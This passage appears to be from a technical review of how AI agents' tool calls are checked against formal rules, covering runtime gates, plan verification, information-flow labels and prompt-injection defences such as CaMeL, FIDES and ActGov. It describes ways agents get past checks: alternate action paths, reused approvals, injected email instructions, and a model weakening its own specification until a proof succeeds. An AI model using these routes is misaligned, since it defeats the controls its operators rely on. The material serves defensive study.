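A checker compares the agent's actions only with the formula, not with the written rule it represents. Suppose the airline had adopted the first refund formula, which accepts a lookup of any reservation. A prover could correctly show that the gate enforces this formula on every possible trace, yet the agent could still refund $900 on a booking it had never opened.

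The airline wouldn't find the problem in its logs either if it counted violations with the same formula. He et al. report that their agents conformed to policy in 100% of tasks, but they counted violations of the same formulas that their monitor enforces. Their result is good evidence that the monitor works but weak evidence that the formulas are right. Dantas et al. warn that verification against a wrong specification gives false assurance. For example, an airline that believes refunds are proved safe may drop the human approval that would have caught the error.

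### Checking the rules themselves

The most direct check is for a person to compare the formulas with the policy. After a model drafts the formulas, He and colleagues go through the policy clause by clause. They check that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, unless the trace lacks the information needed to enforce it. This took a few hours for each benchmark. It doesn't prove that the formulas match the policy, and it depends on the reader noticing formulas that are missing or too weak.

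Software can help people reviewing the rules find some mistakes. AWS first checks that a drafted Cedar rule refers to tools and parameters that exist, then analyses the rules mathematically for further problems. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar analysis that looks for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising conditions under which an action is allowed. These checks cannot detect a wrong amount, such as $2,500 that should have been $250.

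Another method is to translate each rule back into English. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model does this and compares the result with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that the system flags. The first refund formula would become "before any refund, the agent must have looked up a reservation". A careful reader might question "a reservation", but the wording is close enough to the policy that a model or a tired reviewer could accept it.

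Test cases are harder to misread. For each rule, the author can write a few short traces and mark which ones the gate should allow. The trace that looks up A and refunds B exposes the faulty formula. Someone other than the drafting model should choose the cases, because a model that misread the policy may repeat the mistake in its tests.

#### Proving that policy code meets its contract

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go a step further and prove something about the code that enforces a policy. A model reads a safety request in plain language and writes a policy function, a short program that decides whether an action may run. It also writes the function's preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the code and then passes it to a program verifier, which tries to prove

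{C_pre} p {C_post}

The verifier tries to prove that if the preconditions C_pre hold when program p starts, p will finish and the postconditions C_post will hold. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the model tries again.

For refunds, the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is no more than the price paid. The proof would cover every combination of amount and price, but it would not show that the airline wanted this condition. A model wrote the condition, and when no user is available to answer questions, the system picks the most plausible interpretation. After a failed proof, the model may revise the conditions as well as the code, so a proof can succeed because the model weakened the requirement.

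Errors can also enter while the gate is running. The policy function needs values for "amount" and "price paid", and in Miculicich and colleagues' experiments a language model extracts them from the agent's data. If the model takes the price from the customer's message instead of the booking, the verified function will approve the wrong refund.

#### Proving an invariant over every trace

*Tether* instead examines whether a long list of rules, taken together, guarantees what its author wanted. The monitor gives every file a label, from public up to secret, and the label stays with the data when it is copied. For example, the monitor lets an agent upload a harmless report. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory into that report, the report becomes sensitive, and the monitor blocks the same upload command.

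The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules plus many exceptions, too many to judge by eye. *Tether* therefore states seven invariants, conditions that must hold after every allowed action. One is that sensitive data reaches only local machines or the application's own services. The paper then proves in Lean that the policy maintains all seven over traces of any length, using the same method as for the $500 cap earlier. A language model can write such a proof without having to be trusted, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step.

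Seven statements are much easier to check than 24 interacting rules, but someone still has to choose the right seven. They also have to label the files correctly, because a password file labelled public gets no protection.

The proof also concerns abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", not real commands. To find out what a command does, the monitor runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and translates the low-level operations it observes into abstract actions. *Tether* tested this translation with randomly generated workflows and an attacking agent but didn't prove it correct. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% against an early version to 0% after fixes for gaps such as untracked hard links, which give one file several names.

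In recorded runs where the monitor could trace every action, it blocked all 344 attacks but also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). *Tether* refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so the policy may do worse on new work. *Tether* also estimates that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a judgement about content that no rule about data flow can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious.

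### When users write the rules

People who let an agent handle their email and shopping would have to set its rules alone, whereas a company can pay someone to check its rules. Yan tested whether such rules protect these people in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

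One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
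|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-reviewed group, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants later for the own-rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the gap between the own-rules group and those asked to approve each action was larger, at 25.0 points.

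Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. It is unclear why these participants approved so readily, because the groups differed in several ways at once and no real money or messages were at stake.

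The categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the participant had asked for. But breadth doesn't explain every choice. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without interfering with the task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what requests were coming. Yan suggests building narrower rules from the decisions people make while using the system. After a person approves several messages to one recipient, the system could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones.

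## Checking one action at a time with fixed rules

A rule such as "no refund may exceed the price paid" takes effect only when a program applies it to tool calls. The simplest such program is a deterministic gate, which always gives the same verdict for the same action, facts and rules. Ordinary code computes the verdict, so a check usually takes milliseconds and an auditor can rerun any past decision.

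### From tool call to verdict

Suppose a shop's refund agent asks to return $45 to the customer's card for order 1182. A gate would handle the request as follows:

1. Intercept the call before the refund tool receives it.
2. Read the arguments the tool would receive: the order number, the amount and the card.
3. Look up the facts the rules refer to, such as the price paid and any earlier refunds, in the shop's own records.
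4. Evaluate every rule that applies.
5. Return a verdict (allow, refuse or refer to a person), with the reason for any refusal.
6. Log the call, the facts, the version of the rules and the verdict.

As with the Codex sandbox, interception fails if the agent can produce the same effect another way. *guardscope* (2026), a tool that measures which actions a control can check, distinguishes 15 paths an action can take. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel detects nearly every action but doesn't record the content of messages, so it can't enforce a rule about refund amounts. That rule therefore has to be checked at the tool, and the agent must not hold the payment password, which would let it bypass the check.

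The gate also has to read the arguments carefully, because the command that runs may differ from the text the model wrote. For example, `rm -r "$BUILD"/*` appears to empty a build folder, but if the variable `BUILD` is empty, the shell turns it into `rm -r /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. The gate has to work out the variable's value before it applies any rule, and refuse the command if it can't.

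*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends logging everything that went into a decision, so that an auditor can reproduce it. A log of verdicts alone would show that the gate allowed a refund, but not whether the gate had looked up the right order.

### Tying the verdict to what the gate checked

Suppose order 1182 cost $60, and two copies of the agent each request a $45 refund at the same moment. Each check finds no earlier refund and passes, so the customer receives $90. Both results were correct for the records the gate read, but the first refund made the second result out of date. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

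The gate can prevent this by recording the first refund in the same operation as the check, so the second check finds it. Or it can note the order record's version number and have the refund tool reject the call if that number has changed.

The arguments can also change after the check. If the verdict covers only "a refund for order 1182", an agent that has since read a malicious email could use the same approval to pay a different card. The gate should forward the exact call it checked, or attach a cryptographic fingerprint of the arguments for the tool to compare with those it receives, so that any change requires a new check.

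*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested two remedies. In the first, a language model lists pairs of tools where one checks something and the other acts on it, and a monitor halts the agent before it uses such a pair unsafely. The second merges the pair into a single tool, which removes the delay while the agent thinks between the check and the action. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that these remedies and a rewritten prompt together cut the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a 66-task benchmark. Most of the flaws remained, which is a reason to enforce the binding in the tools themselves.

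The gate can also crash, time out or lose its connection to the records. If actions run unchecked in those cases, anyone who can overload the gate can bypass it. The safe default is to refuse actions, at least those that change something. An outage then stops the agent's work, but someone will notice that, whereas a gate that lets everything through could go unnoticed for months.

### Checking that an action is well formed

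A program can detect some mistakes without any company policy, because the action can't do what its author meant. Althoubi measured how many of these mistakes a simple program can catch in shell commands and code edits.

The shell test used 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples and four broken versions of each, making 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One broken version named a program that doesn't exist, another had faulty syntax, another used an invalid long option (such as `--colour`), and the last used an invalid short option (such as `-x`). The verifier tests the syntax with the shell's own parser, looks up the program and compares the options with a list taken from the tool's help pages.

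The rates given earlier, 95.8% of invalid commands caught and 10.0% of valid ones stopped, are for all three checks together. A check took about 2.6 milliseconds once the verifier had read a tool's help pages. The syntax and program checks, which are exact, caught half of the errors on their own and raised no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the verifier had failed to find in the help pages. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and warning about a doubtful option.

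Althoubi used the shell's parser and the program lookup both to confirm that the test commands were invalid and to check them, so those checks were almost certain to catch them. He also cut false alarms to 7.0%, with no loss of detection, by ignoring one ambiguous type of option, but none of the invalid commands used that type, so the test could not have shown a loss. The errors were artificial, and the 42 commands he collected from a Claude model were all valid, so we can't estimate from this study how many real mistakes the verifier would catch.

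The code-edit test produced a clearer lesson. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, then changed the files before applying the edits, as might happen when a colleague saves a change while the agent is working. He inserted or deleted lines above the target, or changed the indentation. The edits identified their target in different ways:

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly, with no error |
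|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact search-and-replace | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate search-and-replace | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (quotes the surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

The remaining edits failed without changing the file, and the agent received an error it could act on. A search-and-replace edit includes the code to be replaced, so it doesn't apply if that code has changed since the agent read it. The editing tool can't make this check when an edit identifies code by line number, because it has no quoted text to compare with the file.

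The zero rates also depend on refusing ambiguous matches. When the tool took the first match instead, exact search-and-replace made silent errors in 2.0% of trials. Approximate matching became much worse on edits with several parts, with a silent error rate of 39.3%. Althoubi's own tool accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single-part edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. Avoiding silent errors is usually worth the extra refusals, since an agent can reread the file and try again.

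These checks establish only that an action is well formed, so they can pass one that nobody wants. An edit that removes a password check can be valid, just like the branch deletion.

### Checking that an action is allowed

To judge whether someone wants an action, a gate needs rules about its effects. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing them. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. This one covers bank transfers (`!` means "not"):

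```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, the gate tests whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, checks with the user. Other rules can stop the task, run a different action or send the decision back to the agent's model. The transfer rule is easy to read, but `is_to_family_member` is a separate program that someone has to write and supply with a correct list of relatives.

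Wang and colleagues tested rules for three kinds of agent. They gave a simulated household robot ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without the rules and none in any category with them, though its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated car with rules obeyed the traffic laws in all eight test scenarios. For an agent that writes code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run after receiving risky instructions. The share was 91% when the researchers left out two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. They judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Evaluating a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average.

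The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that the language can express such rules but don't show that a company's rules would cover risks it hasn't thought of. When OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

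#### Rules checked against every combination of facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection, so its rules have to cover context as well as the command. It describes every proposed call with a fixed set of fields, each with a few possible values. The fields record, for example, whether the task needs the tool, where an argument came from and whether an approval is outstanding.

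The rules then apply to these fields in three layers. The first limits the agent to the tools and resources its task needs. The second bans certain actions in every task, such as outgoing network actions based on injected content. The third sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as requiring approval when the source of an argument is uncertain.

A language model drafts the rules before deployment, and a program called a solver looks for gaps. It searches for a combination of field values r and a verdict v that the rules P permit but that break a stated security requirement A:

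∃ r, v. P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

If the solver finds a combination of field values that breaks the requirement, the rules need repair. If it finds none, no such combination exists, because each field has a finite number of possible values and the search covers every combination. At run time, the gate only has to fill in the fields and apply the finished rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Between 3.1% and 6.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the agent's model, and none succeeded with *ActGov*. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which the agent must follow some instructions from outside sources, 3.6% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence and at most 0.7% with *ActGov*.

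These figures come from rules that the researchers had refined on half of the attack cases in the same benchmark. With rules from the other benchmark, one agent completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60% under the matching rules and 77% with no defence. No attack succeeded, but a company with unusual tools would have to prepare its own rules before it could use such a gate. The solver's guarantee has the same gap as the proofs in *VeriGuard*, because a language model fills in some of the fields, including the source of an argument.

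#### Rules taken from the user's instruction

A general policy can't tell the gate which restaurant the user wanted to book. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, built VeriSafe Agent to derive such rules from the instruction itself. It checks agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. For "reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", a language model writes a rule along these lines:

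name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available = true → Reserve

Every condition on the left must be true before the agent may reserve. The app's developer declares which facts matter and how each button changes them, so the gate can predict a tap's effect before the app carries it out. If the agent has selected restaurant S, the gate blocks the reservation and reports the condition that failed.

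A fact the app hasn't yet shown counts as undefined, and any condition on it counts as false, so the agent can't reserve a table until the app has confirmed that one is available. This works because the rule lists what must be true before the agent can act. A rule that lists reasons to block an action, such as "block the payment if the recipient is on the fraud list", would let the payment through whenever the list was missing, unless the gate had a separate check that refused actions when facts were missing.

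In tests on 300 instructions across 18 apps, the best version judged 98.3% of cases correctly. It wrongly rejected 2.7% of correct runs and missed 0.7% of incorrect ones. Its explanations also helped the agent, which used GPT-4o. Of 25 difficult instructions, the agent completed 10 by itself, 19 with feedback from the basic version and 23 with feedback from a version that could use rules from earlier successes.

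The system's weak point is that it blocks an action outright only if the agent has marked that action as critical. For other actions, it gives a warning and lets the agent proceed if it tries the same action again. An agent that misunderstands a button may also fail to mark it as critical, so it would be safer for the developer to mark payments, messages and bookings. The system also compares names less strictly than one would expect from formal logic. A language model scores how similar two strings are, and a score of 0.7 counts as a match, so the system could mistake one restaurant for another with a similar name.

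### Tracking where data came from

In a method called information-flow control, labels like those that *Tether* attaches to files can also protect against injected instructions, without the gate having to detect them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual scales for the labels, integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). When data mix, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted.

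Confidentiality labels can also list who may read a document. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The gate would block an email sending that summary to Cara.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and the gate blocks email to outside addresses whether or not the attack fooled the model.

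But the same label can block the email the user asked for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion. After enough mixing, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The systems CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

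*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a system in which a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools or change the program. For example, the program might have the quarantined model find an address in an email, then send a document to that address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. If an attacker has altered the address, the program will still try to send the document there, but this check can block a private document from going to an address taken from an untrusted email.

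FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the main model choose its steps as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted or secret, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the data, and the answer must fit a fixed format, such as yes or no. A one-word answer can't contain an injected instruction, but an attacker who controls the data may still be able to change a no to a yes. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

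#### The cost in completed tasks

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading the data. For example, if a user asks it to "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", it can't choose its tools until it has read the list. Hiding the list keeps the agent safe but prevents it from completing the request, while showing it gives whoever wrote the entries some influence over what the agent does.

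With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent loop when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. These figures show that hiding data selectively works better than just labelling everything, but they don't measure the full loss in performance compared with an unprotected agent. Even with the policy checks switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

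Published accounts of CaMeL's cost conflict. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls it comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues found a far higher cost when they ran it against *ActGov*. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model, they measured:

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding |
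|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| *ActGov* | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| CaMeL (adapted) | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task columns cover runs without an attack. Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their own test set-up and compared it with a system they had designed, so their figures may understate what CaMeL can do. The zero on AgentDyn still fits CaMeL's design, because a program written before the agent has read anything can't easily follow instructions that arrive later. Anyone choosing between these systems should run them on their own tasks, with the protection on and off.

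### What a gate that sees only the past can enforce

A limit that Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* applies to every gate of this kind. He considered monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Because such a monitor has no information about future steps, or about what the system would have done in other circumstances, it can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. A safety property is a requirement that, if violated, is violated at a definite step.

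His example of an enforceable policy is "no message may be sent after a file has been read". The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the system reads a file, after which it blocks every message.

Such a monitor can't enforce a requirement that something eventually happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this limit to agents with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent asks to pay, the gate can't determine whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, but if it refuses, it also blocks agents that would have complied. A builder can often substitute a safety property, such as "no second payment until the agent has confirmed the first", or provide a single tool that pays and confirms.

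Information flow is hard to check for a different reason. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't observe that in a single run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading files, which also blocks harmless messages. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES make the same compromise more precisely, which is one reason agents complete fewer tasks with them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that monitors can't enforce rules about the purpose for which an agent uses data, for similar reasons.

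#### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Within Schneider's limit, a gate can still consider much more of an agent's history than most access controls do. For example, a company may let an agent read a customer database and email an outside consultant, but forbid the email once the agent has read the database.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of everything relevant up to that point:

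π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P the path of steps it has taken so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record that all the organisation's agents share. From these inputs, the function is meant to return the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

The gate can check most policies without rereading the whole path each time by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval and how many steps the agent has taken. One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies computes a score whenever the agent tries to send something outside, dividing the highest sensitivity so far by the maximum on the scale. If the agent has read data at level 3 of 4, the score is 0.75. The score depends on how somebody chose the scale and doesn't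 measure the probability of a leak, so the threshold for refusing still needs testing. Kaptein and colleagues present a design and report no experiments.

A running total, like the one that enforced the $500 payment cap, also summarises the path. Ray's example keeps a separate total for each recipient and day. How the builder defines the total matters as much as the limit, because under a $500 cap an agent could still send $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, or split a larger payment between two accounts that belong to the same person.

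The shared record Σ is needed when a violation involves more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep confidential deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent's own history covers both the advisory and the trading side, so a separate gate for each agent would allow every step. A common gate could refuse the delegation if it had already recorded what the advisory agent read.

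Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs and work out what every possible run would do. These tools have nothing to analyse when an agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last one, unless the agent first writes out a plan.

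## Proving a whole plan safe before its first step

If an agent writes out its plan first, a checker can examine every step and branch before the agent acts. It can find a required step that the plan leaves out, a branch with no way forward, or two steps that the rules forbid in combination. A gate that checks one action at a time finds these problems late or not at all. Dantas and colleagues rank the safety of whole plans among the field's most important open problems.

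### What a plan check can find

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer security. An agent investigates alerts for a company and can isolate a computer from the network. It must request approval before it isolates a computer, and it must eventually resolve any incident ticket it opens or pass it to a specialist team. If the agent never asks for approval, a gate on single actions refuses the isolation, but only after a long investigation. As explained earlier, such a gate can't enforce the ticket rule at all.

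A written plan removes this limit because it fixes what can come later. CaMeLoT takes the program that CaMeL's privileged model writes at the start of a task and converts it into a diagram of states. A model checker, which is a program that explores every path through such a diagram, then tests rules such as

AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved ∨ ticket escalated))

AG means "at every point on every path", AF means "eventually, on every path from here", and ∨ means "or". If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan.

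The researchers wrote seven rules and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that checks each call only for untrusted data caught one. The researchers chose rules that a per-call check can't express, so the score doesn't show how often real plans have such faults. A plan check can't replace the per-call check. Of the 28 policies that CaMeL enforces on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeLoT could check 22 from the plan alone. The other six depend on facts that only appear at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

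A proof may also cover less than a rule's description suggests. One of the seven rules is described as "human approval before strong action", but its formula requires only that the agent has called the approval tool. The researchers' safe plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without using the answer. The proof would hold even if the person refused, so the company would depend on the approval tool to stop the program.

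### A plan to cancel a reservation

*Soteria*, a system by He and colleagues, also tracks the data passed between steps. Its plans consist of states joined by transitions. A transition can call one tool and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take the transition.

In their main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Two rules apply. The agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the booking, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of the booking. (The airline's full policy also allows later cancellations in some cases, such as for insured customers.) A language model proposes this plan, slightly simplified here:

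```
LOOKUP:       booking = look up the reservation    → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = time since booking           → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours ≤ 24                        → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                            → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel the reservation               → DONE
```

DONE and NOT_PERMITTED are terminal states, where the plan ends. In the second, the agent stops without cancelling.

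#### Carrying facts from state to state

Before the plan runs, the verifier doesn't know what the booking contains. At each state it therefore keeps a formula, Σ, that describes everything that could be true there. To get the formula for the next state, it adds the guard g and the tool's postcondition Q:

Σ(next state) = Σ(current state) ∧ g ∧ Q

When two transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". For the cancellation plan, the facts build up like this:

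| State | Facts on arrival |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | The reservation number is valid (the plan's own precondition) |
| CHECK_AGE | As above, and `booking` is the record for that number |
| CHECK_RULES | As above, and `hours` is the age of that booking |
| DO_CANCEL | As above, and `hours` ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | As for CHECK_RULES, and `hours` > 24 |

The verifier also logs the tool calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results. The reservation number and the booking's age are variables, so a proof covers every booking, not just this customer's.

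#### The three conditions

Soteria turns the requirements on a plan into verification conditions, which are logical statements that must all be true for the plan to be correct. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove them.

**Every tool's precondition holds.** For each call to a tool a, the facts at that point must guarantee the tool's precondition Pₐ:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ

If the cancellation tool requires a valid reservation number, for example, the fact from LOOKUP guarantees it.

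**The plan can't get stuck.** It must be possible to reach every state, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The guards here are `hours` ≤ 24 and `hours` > 24, which cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have no permitted next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the verifier would reject the plan.

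**Every path obeys the policy.** At each terminal state, the verifier tests every rule against the log of the path that led there. In the notation used earlier for refunds, the rule about flown bookings is

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

For every cancellation c there must be an earlier call c′ to the NoFlown tool, for the same reservation, which returned "true".

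The path to NOT_PERMITTED contains no cancellation, so it can't break the rule. The path to DONE contains one cancellation and no call to NoFlown, so no c′ exists and the formula is false. Dafny reports the failure. Before the agent has called any tool, Soteria rejects the plan and reports to the model which rule failed.

#### The repair

The model has to add the missing check, but just calling the tool wouldn't be enough. The rule requires the answer "true", and the tool might return "false". The plan therefore also has to use the answer:

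```
LOOKUP:       booking = look up the reservation    → CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  unflown = call NoFlown               → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = time since booking           → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if unflown and hours ≤ 24            → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                            → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel the reservation               → DONE
```

The agent can now reach DO_CANCEL only if `unflown` is true. On every path with a cancellation, it has therefore already called NoFlown for the same reservation and received the right answer, so the proof succeeds.

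Longer tasks would need much longer plans, so Soteria lets the model assemble them from sub-plans that Soteria has already verified. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", the model combines a cancellation sub-plan with a refund sub-plan. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a single tool with its own precondition and postcondition. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans but only 38 of 60 without them. If a plan still fails after eight retries, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan and a warning about the unproved rules.

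### When the agent departs from the plan

The proof applies to the plan, but a language model still chooses each call at run time and may depart from the plan. Soteria therefore checks every call again. Suppose the agent looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the record of calls so far, finds no NoFlown call, and blocks the cancellation with a message that the agent must make that call first. The agent also sees the remaining steps of the plan, which Soteria shortens as results come in. The agent makes the missing call, gets "true" and tries the cancellation again.

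This guidance is the main practical advantage over a gate that only blocks actions. Agents often fail to recover when an action is blocked, as the study of small models on airline and retail tasks found. A verified plan gives them steps that the rules allow.

Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan permits next. Suppose the customer also asks about a second reservation just before the cancellation. Strict mode blocks the agent from looking it up, even though the lookup is harmless, because the plan doesn't include it. Ordinary mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule. Strict mode has no separate monitor and accepts only fully verified plans. He and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

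### How well verified plans work

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline requests, 114 retail requests and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and command lines. They compared it with four alternatives. The first was an agent with the policy in its instructions but no gate. NeMo Guardrails used a second model to judge each call. AgentSpec, described earlier, and Agent Behavioral Contracts applied formal rules while the agent ran.

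No run with Soteria broke a rule that its monitor enforces. The alternatives avoided violations in at most 93% of runs. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Agent's model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
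| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, but it is harder to tell how much the proofs contribute. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave 44% success and 13 violations. Adding verification gave 46% and 10 violations, and then adding sub-plans gave 50% and 12. Adding the run-time monitor raised success to 60% and removed all the violations. The researchers didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so we can't tell whether the final result depends on the proof.

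Having any clear plan also seems to help. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a gate often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With Soteria's plan, which named the change to make, it always made the change. This improvement came from guidance rather than from preventing harm.

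If rule violations are ignored, the unprotected Opus agent completed 30.2% of Toolathlon tasks, compared with 18.6% under Soteria. Soteria still scores higher in the table because most of the unprotected agent's completed tasks broke a rule. Many of the broken rules concerned good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it, so the difference might matter less to a user than the table suggests.

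The main results also come from one attempt at each task. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% (95% confidence interval 46.3 to 55.3) and AgentSpec 48.0% (45.5 to 50.5). The intervals overlap, so this test doesn't establish that Soteria has an advantage over AgentSpec.

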